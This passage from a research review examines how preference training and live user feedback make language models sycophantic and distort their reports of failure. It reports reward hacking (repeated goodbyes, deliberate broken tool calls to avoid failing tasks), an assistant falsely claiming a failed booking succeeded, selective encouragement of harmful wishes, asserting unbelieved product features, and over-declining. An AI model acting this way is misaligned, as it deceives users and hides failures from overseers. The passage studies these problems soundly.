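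In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. The table shows the scores just before and just after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% to 48.0% | 60.5% to 63.8% | 50.9% to 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 91.8% to 91.8% | 79.6% to 81.8% | 84.8% to 92.0% |
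| Validates or avoids challenging the user | 76.6% to 74.2% | 83.9% to 87.9% | 74.5% to 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, but most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Rewarding correctness therefore doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy on questions the reward doesn't cover.

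These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also came largely from language models, so the comparison provides little evidence about human annotators.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways. It gave up the correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. In half of the preference data, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training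 on this half alone raised the rate to 35%, and training on it with the preferred and rejected answers swapped lowered the rate to 0.6%.

The preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones, so this is not the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. About 6% of each endorsed the user's position. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. The model seems to have learned the large model's sycophancy from subtle differences spread across the whole dataset, and removing 60,000 of the most suspicious examples did not help. In Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a mixture of models, sycophancy fell slightly at the same stage. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy even if no judge prefers sycophantic answers.

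Studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 model versions from five families. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards it, and they shifted more for a professor's claim than for an unreliable stranger's. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Later versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This tendency appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In Tülu 3, preference training then reduced it.

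Yao and colleagues also explain why a drop in changed answers can be misleading. Later training makes a model put much more probability on its first answer, so a suggestion of the same strength changes the answer less often. This may explain why, in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), pretrained Llama 3.1 8B followed misleading cues on 81% of matched questions and its fully trained version on 58%. The extra probability makes a first answer harder to change whether it is right or wrong, so it also makes the model harder to correct.

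### Sycophancy in current models

The newest models are still sycophantic by most measures. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations that 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more for than against, with no trend over time. The count is a rough measure, since a good plan deserves more support than opposition.

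*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that training them to follow instructions could make small models more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, but usually made large ones less likely to.

Developers report progress on their own tests. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. These tests are hard to compare with each other or with academic tests. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers were not checking whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

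## What models learn from live user reactions

Shapira and colleagues suspected that sycophancy would get worse when users rate answers to their own questions, as they do in a live product. Several developers have described the results of training models on these reactions. Some chatbots learned to please users at the expense of other qualities, and a coding agent learned to avoid tasks it was likely to fail.

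### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and then used it to train the chatbot. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

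The researchers' training set had one million messages, labelled 1 if the user added a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so they raised the share in the training set to 10%. This labelling treats a user who liked a message but did nothing the same as one who hated it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reaction as the result of two separate events: the user likes the response, and the user acts on that opinion. A model trained to predict hearts therefore converges to the probability that a user likes the message, multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it adds a heart. Suppose 60% of users like an answer about tax and 60% like a friendly goodbye. If one in 1,000 satisfied users adds a heart to the tax answer and one in 100 adds a heart to the goodbye, the goodbye scores ten times as high.

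The reward model predicted hearts very well, with an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta measured in live tests. But Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, although users did give hearts to answers they thought were correct. It also sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, and filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

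The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
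| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. In such a model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that annotators prefer one answer to the other. If Meta reports the raw scores, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from roughly 10 per 10,000 messages to 13.

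The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes account for only about two percentage points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer, more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues observed. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

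### What hearts did to refusals and questions

The chatbot's false-refusal rates of 14.9%, 13.8% and 14.6% show no clear shift, although training on a reward model that marked down valid refusals might have made it refuse less. The moderate version had the lowest rate, and Han and colleagues don't give the number of test prompts, so the differences could be due to chance. They relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias against refusals, which may be why that bias had no visible effect. The rates cover only refusals of harmless requests, and the researchers didn't measure how often the chatbot admitted that it couldn't answer.

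Both versions trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The count covers questions at the end of a message, such as an offer of further help, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot asked fewer useful clarifying questions.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later project at Meta, provides more direct evidence on clarifying questions. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained small models to predict user reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then gave one to the final answer. The thumbs-up predictor therefore learned to score long answers above clarifying questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible. Users also tended to give a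 thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common.

Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and used them only as additional scores when choosing which responses to train on. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who also marked false refusals. On user traffic, false refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions, although they rose temporarily.

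The project also shows how a predictor can lose its value once developers optimize for it. A reward model trained on annotated user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, a much larger margin than usual. But in the live test, one of Meta's two engagement measures barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The 0.95 correlation in the study of hearts came from chatbots that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, so it may not hold for chatbots trained to earn them.

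### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

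OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

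OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change it caused. Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because its three chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts.

OpenAI still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Both can be right, since a thumbs-down can be informative even if a thumbs-up is not.

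OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations of the update generally looked good. The small number of users in a live trial seemed to like the update, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was judging the update partly by the same kind of reaction that had trained it. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called the decision wrong.

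Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which should help with errors that users discover later, such as a wrong train time, but not with those they never discover. Neither account says whether the update changed how often the model declined to answer or admitted uncertainty.

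More recent evidence suggests that thumbs ratings can still reward harmful behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that the assistant might disempower the user, for example by taking over the user's judgment. Conversations with moderate or severe signs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They may also differ in topic, so the comparison doesn't prove that the disempowering behaviour caused the higher ratings.

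### When users punish an admission of failure

Before these incidents, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested the risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on positive and negative ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one task, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and training taught the assistant to avoid mentioning it. Instead, it said that the booking had succeeded, suggested that the user might not want the trip after all, or kept asking for details as if it hadn't tried to book. An accurate predictor of its own failures would not have prevented this, because the assistant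 already had the error message.

Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie about the booking, but the assistant learned to discourage the user from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

In a second experiment, which used conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made 2% of the simulated users gullible and willing to reward the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. The model learned to encourage such wishes in the gullible users while behaving appropriately with the others. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't imitate the gullible users.

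The same process might teach a model to admit failure only to users who tolerate it, although Williams and colleagues didn't test this. Their results show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often it does so in real products. They designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the models they trained were small by the standards of 2024. They found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

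### A coding agent that avoided likely failures

Cursor's Composer is a coding agent, a model that works on programming tasks by calling tools, such as those for reading files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) explains how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. In live tests of Composer 1.5, this training made the agent's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

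Training on live user reactions also taught Cursor's agent, Composer, to avoid work. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to deliberately make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt is worth −0.6 points on average. A broken call scores 0, so training favours it over trying. On a task with a 90% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.8 points on average, so training favours trying. To choose correctly between trying and making a broken call, the agent must estimate whether it will fail.

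The estimate could be accurate and still not help the user. An agent that expects to fail could say so, or it could try the task and warn the user to check the result. A broken call gives the user neither an attempt nor a warning, but it protects the agent's score. Cursor hasn't published how often Composer made broken calls on easy and hard tasks, so nobody outside the company can judge how accurate Composer's estimates were.

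The second problem was that Composer learned to postpone risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues wanted the agent to ask when a request was ambiguous, but their reward function never made editing more attractive than asking further questions. The rate of edits fell steeply until they noticed and changed the reward.

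Meta's thumbs-up predictor undervalued clarifying questions and Cursor's reward overvalued them because the companies treated responses without a user judgment differently. Meta labeled a question without a thumbs-up as a negative example. Cursor's agent could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead.

Cursor now counts broken tool calls as negative examples. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further penalties, such as one for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished, and says the team adds new rewards as unwanted behaviours appear. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar corrections to another agent. After training on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, the agent began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced this by penalising needless follow-ups,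 clarifying instead of answering, and unwarranted refusals. They set the size of each penalty according to how well an automatic grader's judgments matched human labels.

### How the reward for declining sets the threshold

Streeter's rule for when to answer assumes that declining earns nothing. Suppose it earns d points instead, while a right answer still gains R and a wrong one loses L. Answering has the higher expected reward when

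cR − (1 − c)L > d,

so the threshold for c, the probability of a correct answer, is

t = (L + d)/(R + L).

If R and L are both 1, the threshold is 50% when d is zero, as *TIAR* (2026) also derives. It rises to 65% if declining scores 0.3 and falls to 25% if declining scores −0.5. If declining scores the same as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer.

With satisfaction labels, s replaces c and users determine all three rewards. For Nahar's participants, who rated wrong answers above declines, the threshold is below zero. Cursor's developers had accidentally set the reward for a broken call to zero, which was too high. Making it negative removes the agent's incentive to escape a penalty by making a broken call. But if an honest "I can't do this" received the same penalty as a broken call, the agent would also have a reason to avoid saying it.

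In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of d directly. They trained two small models on medical exam questions, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know". All the labels recorded correctness.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold from the formula | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
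|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The same change in reward moved Granite from never declining to always declining, while Qwen reached only 41%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but these are large. Granite was right about half the time, which may have put many questions close to the threshold. At a reward of zero, it chose fairly well which questions to answer and got about 15 of every 21 right. But compared with the model that never declined, it gave up about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 45 wrong ones. A high rate of declines can therefore come from a badly set reward even when the model has useful information about its own mistakes. To tell whether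 the reward is badly set or the model lacks that information, developers can make it attempt the questions it declined and check the answers.

A model doesn't always settle at the formula's threshold. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve school maths problems and to say "I don't know". With low penalties for wrong answers, it kept answering most problems even when its initial success rate was below the threshold. With a penalty that required 90% accuracy, its accuracy on the problems it answered was only 77% to 80%, and it declined even some problems it had solved every time before training. Its decisions depended on more than its chance of solving each problem.

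Part of the reason is that a model's ability and its willingness to answer change at the same time. In many current methods, the model writes several responses to the same question, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. *KARL* (2026) points out that if every attempted answer in a group is wrong, "I don't know" is above average as long as it earns more than a wrong answer. Early in training, when many attempts fail, this can push the model towards declining every question. Once the model always declines, all its responses earn the same reward, and it no longer makes the attempts that could reveal an improvement.

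The opposite can happen when a model almost never declines at the start. On a set of difficult maths problems, Granite initially said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. Jha and colleagues trained it with a reward of −0.25 for declining, and it ended up never declining, although it still got 34% of the problems wrong. They attribute this to reinforcement learning having almost no cases of "I don't know" to reward.

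## Whether the model still knows when it is wrong

A model that never declines may still have the information needed to decline well. If so, a developer might get it to decline well again with a small correction. If training has destroyed the information, the model has to relearn it from correctness labels.

Training on satisfaction could affect what a model knows and reports about its own errors in three ways. The model could lose the information about whether its answers are correct. It could keep that information but stop using it when stating its confidence or deciding whether to answer. Or it could learn a second estimate, of whether the user will be pleased, and use that instead.

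In the invented examples from earlier, the model is often wrong on the dosage question, but nearly everyone is satisfied with its answer. Its answer to the retirement question is nearly always right but often disappoints. After erasure, nothing inside the model would distinguish the two questions by accuracy. After disconnection, something inside it still would, but the model might sound equally sure of both answers. With a second estimate, it would sound sure about the dosage and decline the retirement question, though it might answer that question for someone who expected bad news.

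| | Internal information about correctness | Stated confidence | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Lost | Unrelated to correctness, and hard to repair | Unrelated to failures |
| Disconnection | Intact | Unrelated to correctness, but easy to repair | Too rare or too common, whoever is asking |
| Second estimate | Intact, alongside information about the user's likely reaction | Follows expected satisfaction | Most common where the answer would displease, so they vary with the user |

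These effects can occur together. None of them applies to a filter like Copilot's, which is a separate program, because training it on acceptances leaves the language model unchanged. They become possible when the answering model itself is trained on satisfaction, as in RLHF.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers often look for information inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They run the model on, say, 1,000 questions, record the numbers it computes at one point in its processing, and label each question by whether the model answered correctly. The probe learns a weighted sum of those numbers that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the probe also works on new questions, the activity contains information about correctness.

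A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers test for this by steering, which means pushing the model's internal activity along the direction the probe found and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes earlier work by Genadi and colleagues, who could read sycophancy from several parts of a model but had limited success steering with a direction their probe had found.

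A probe may also appear to detect a hidden internal state when it is only picking up traces of the text the model has written. This could have happened in Baez and colleagues' study, because they recorded activity at the end of the model's reply, after it had already given in to the user or held firm. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested for this problem by comparing probes with classifiers that had only the text. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe was 15.2 points more accurate than the text classifier. In two Qwen models, the probe had no advantage when the test included weak cases of sycophancy, and an advantage of only 3 to 5 points on the strongest cases.

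A failed probe is weak evidence that the model has lost the information, since the information may have moved or taken a form that a simple classifier can't read. The more informative test is to train a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the model after further training. If the probe still works, the information is still there in much the same form.

### What survives ordinary training

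Two studies used this test, though neither trained a model on user satisfaction. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta released for chat. They gave both models simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and averaged each model's internal activity separately for the true and false statements. The difference between the two averages is a "truthfulness direction", which works as a probe.

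The direction barely changed. On six sets of statements, a probe from the pretrained model was between 81% and 99% accurate on the finished model, at most 2.3 percentage points worse than a probe from the finished model. Steering with the pretrained model's direction also switched the finished model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as steering with the finished model's own direction, so the finished model was using the information.

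Training changed the direction for refusing harmful requests. Adding the finished model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of a set of harmless requests, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Training can evidently change how a model refuses without changing how it judges statements, which is roughly what disconnection requires. But these refusals were based on policy, not on uncertainty about an answer. It is also easier for a model to recognize that a statement it is given about a city is false than to recognize that its own half-remembered answer is wrong.

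In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and answers, which made it much more likely to make up answers to questions that have none. Probes of the model's internal states could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, including a probe trained before this fine-tuning. About 60 further training steps on examples of honest answers restored much of the lost behaviour.

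The model may have recovered fast because it relearned the skill quickly, so the researchers also tried a repair that relies more on what the model already had. They found the neurons that mattered most for honest declines and least for the new task, reset them to their earlier values, and made small adjustments to fit them to the rest of the model. On questions about things that don't exist, the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 14 to 36 percentage points, while its accuracy on the new task stayed at about 30%.

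On questions with false premises, however, the same repair narrowed the gap from 23 points to 18, presumably because the model began to decline more questions of both kinds. Many of the unanswerable questions would also seem odd to anyone, and a probe that detects oddness might miss an ordinary question that this particular model gets wrong, such as the bridge question.

### What a shopping assistant believed and what it claimed

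*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing satisfaction training itself. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The paper compares two small Llama models, trained for immediate user satisfaction in an earlier project on hindsight feedback, with the same models before that training.

Each model played a shopping assistant. A customer who could see only the prices of three products asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. The assistant also had a table of product details. Across 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the table listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or left it out. Another language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer. The results for Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF,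 were as follows.

| What the table showed | Claimed the feature was present | Was uncertain | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% to 97.8% | 8.8% to 1.0% | 3.7% to 1.2% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% to 84.5% | 62.3% to 9.7% | 16.8% to 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% to 67.9% | 26.3% to 6.3% | 61.9% to 25.8% |

The middle row is the closest result in this literature to a decline in capability, because the honest reply there is that the assistant doesn't know. The assistant gave that reply 62% of the time before RLHF and 10% afterwards. For the older Llama 2 model, the rate fell from 62% to 11%. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

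To find out what the assistant "believed", Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability p that it gave to the feature being present. They then defined a Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where y is 1 if the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature and 0 if it said that it didn't, and r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs exactly, or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

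A higher index doesn't prove that beliefs stayed the same. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.9 for half of all products and 0.1 for the rest, and says "yes" to 90% of the first half and 10% of the second. The correlation is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If training leaves those beliefs alone but makes the model say "yes" to 98% of the first half and 70% of the second, which is disconnection, the index rises to 0.62. If training instead scrambles the beliefs and leaves the claims alone, which is erasure, the index rises to about 1.

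Liang and colleagues conclude that the model was uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. They plot the assistant's claims against its beliefs and show that RLHF made it assert features more often, especially when its belief in them was low. The assistant therefore still had low beliefs after training, which it would not if it had come to believe its own claims. The paper doesn't separately measure how accurate the beliefs were before and after training, so it can't rule out that training also erased some of the model's knowledge. The "belief" is also taken from the model's answer to another question, not from its internal activity. That arguably makes the result more useful, because it suggests that a developer could get an honest answer by asking in a different format.

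The experiment supports disconnection over erasure, but it can't distinguish disconnection from a second estimate. The researchers always asked about the cheapest product because finding the desired feature at the lowest price would please the customer most, so "yes" was the pleasing answer in every scenario. A model that had learned to say "yes" to everyone would behave the same way as one that predicted each customer's reaction. Including customers who hoped to hear "no", such as a parent looking for a phone without internet access, would help tell the two apart.

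The assistant also only had to read a table, which is much easier than judging whether it remembers a fact correctly.

### Confidence that pleases the reward model

When a model states how likely it is to be right, a reward model may score that statement like any other part of the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3 out of 10. The reward models consistently rated the same answer higher when the added confidence score was high, whether the answer was good or bad. Training a model with such a reward model should raise its stated confidence regardless of its accuracy.

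The researchers then used RLHF to train Llama 3 8B in two ways with the same ordinary reward model. In one, no training prompts asked for a confidence score. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model evaluated the scores directly. The table shows how well Llama's stated confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones on six question sets when it answered without first reasoning in writing.

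| Llama 3 8B | AUC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| After RLHF, no confidence requested in training | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| After RLHF, confidence requested in training | 0.50 to 0.52 |

After the reward model had judged the scores, they carried almost no information about correctness on any of the six sets. Both disconnection and erasure predict this for stated confidence. The scores could not fall far, though, because they started only slightly better than chance, and far worse than those of the predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on correctness labels. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

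Better calibration can hide this kind of damage. After RLHF with no requests for confidence, the model's ranking got worse on five of the six sets, but its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, improved on four, and accuracy rose on all four of those. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of 23 points if it is right 72% of the time and 19 points if it is right 76% of the time. The error shrinks because more answers are right, but a gate still can't use the confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones.

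Leng and colleagues tested only what the models stated. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, measured the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which are closer to an internal readout. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, 0.2 for hedging, and −1 for contradicting that answer, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of its preferred option as its confidence.

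Calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38), and not the collapse the paper's title suggests. A control model trained on correct trivia answers had a calibration error of 0.099. Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.9%.

This null result fits the view that rewarding agreement leaves a model's information about correctness in place, but it may also mean that the training did very little. Before training, Qwen corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts Sahoo inspected, so there was not much agreement to reward. The main results don't include a test of whether the trained model agreed with wrong answers more often. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include an increase of a few hundredths. Sahoo measured answer probabilities on questions without a planted answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would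 decline to answer more or less often, or sound surer of itself in conversation.

### The signal behind "I can't answer"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of the mechanism that makes a model decline a question it can't answer. The researchers asked small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, so the labels were based on correctness. They then used a tool that splits a model's activity into separate signals, called features, and looked for features that were active only for known names or only for unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

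These features affect whether the model declines to answer. The chat version of the smallest model declined nearly every question when the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature, and far fewer questions about names it didn't know when they removed it. The effects were weaker in larger models. The researchers had found the features in the version that had only been pretrained, so the training that taught the chat model to say "I don't know" seems to have connected declining to a signal that already existed. Later training could presumably break that connection.

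In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, declines to answer by default. Its "can't answer" features are active for any question unless features for known names and known answers switch them off. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, they are switched off and it answers "basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up athlete, they stay on and it apologizes. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random.

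The signal can be wrong in ordinary use. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and they kept it from declining even though it had no paper of his to name. Suppressing these features eventually made the model decline. So this mechanism partly tracks familiarity with the subject, which only roughly indicates how likely the model is to answer correctly. For example, a model might confidently answer a question about an obscure bridge because the bridge is in a well-known town.

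If users dislike it when the model declines to answer, satisfaction training could weaken the default or make the known-answer features easier to activate, while leaving the information about which names are familiar in place. That would be disconnection, but neither group compared the mechanism before and after such training. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features a great deal to affect behaviour, and turning up the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

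### A separate path for the user's opinion

To base its reports on a second estimate, a model has to track the user separately from the facts. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, do part of this. They carry the user's stated opinion forward early in the model's processing, before it retrieves an answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact, so the facts must have remained available.

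In these cases the user's opinion biases the retrieval itself, so the model may never settle on the right answer before giving the wrong one. This timing complicates the idea that the model retrieves the right answer and then withholds it. A probe for correctness might then give different results depending on whether the user had stated an opinion, even though the model's stored knowledge was the same.

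Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), as described by Baez and colleagues, found separate directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and could steer each on its own. Baez and colleagues compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on one kind worked nearly as well on the other, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from above 0.90 to between 0.61 and 0.70 when the probe was tested on the other kind. A sycophancy detector trained on factual disputes could therefore catch most sycophancy about opinions in one model but miss much of it in another.

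An opinion signal is different from a prediction of whether the user will be pleased. The best behavioural hint of such a prediction comes from Williams and colleagues, whose model encouraged harmful wishes only in simulated users who would reward it for doing so. The model must have picked up something about how each user would react. But the researchers didn't look inside the model for an estimate of that reaction, or test whether the model's stated confidence or its decisions to decline matched it.

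### The missing experiment

A direct test would train two failure predictors that differ only in their labels, one using correctness and the other user satisfaction. A single model would answer each request in a set once. Staff would check every answer against a test or reference, and the person who asked would rate it. Every answer would have to be shown to that person, since a blocked answer gets no rating. The people should be asking questions they care about, unlike the participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues.

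The two predictors would get the same inputs, starting weights and number of examples. A useful control would be a third predictor trained on correctness labels, with labels flipped at random as often as satisfaction and correctness disagree. Any difference between this control and the predictor trained on satisfaction would then come from which answers users misjudge, not how often they misjudge them.

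An ordinary test set would hide much of the difference. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the correctness and satisfaction labels disagree on only 100: 50 right answers that displease users and 50 wrong ones that please them. A predictor that predicted every user's reaction perfectly would have an AUC for correctness of 0.88, which most developers would be happy with. On the 100 disagreements alone, its AUC would be zero. The test set should therefore include many answers of each kind (right and pleasing, right and displeasing, wrong and pleasing, wrong and displeasing), and results should be reported separately for each. If a gate declines 60% of one group of requests and 50% of another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires nearly 400 requests in each group, assuming the groups are independent.

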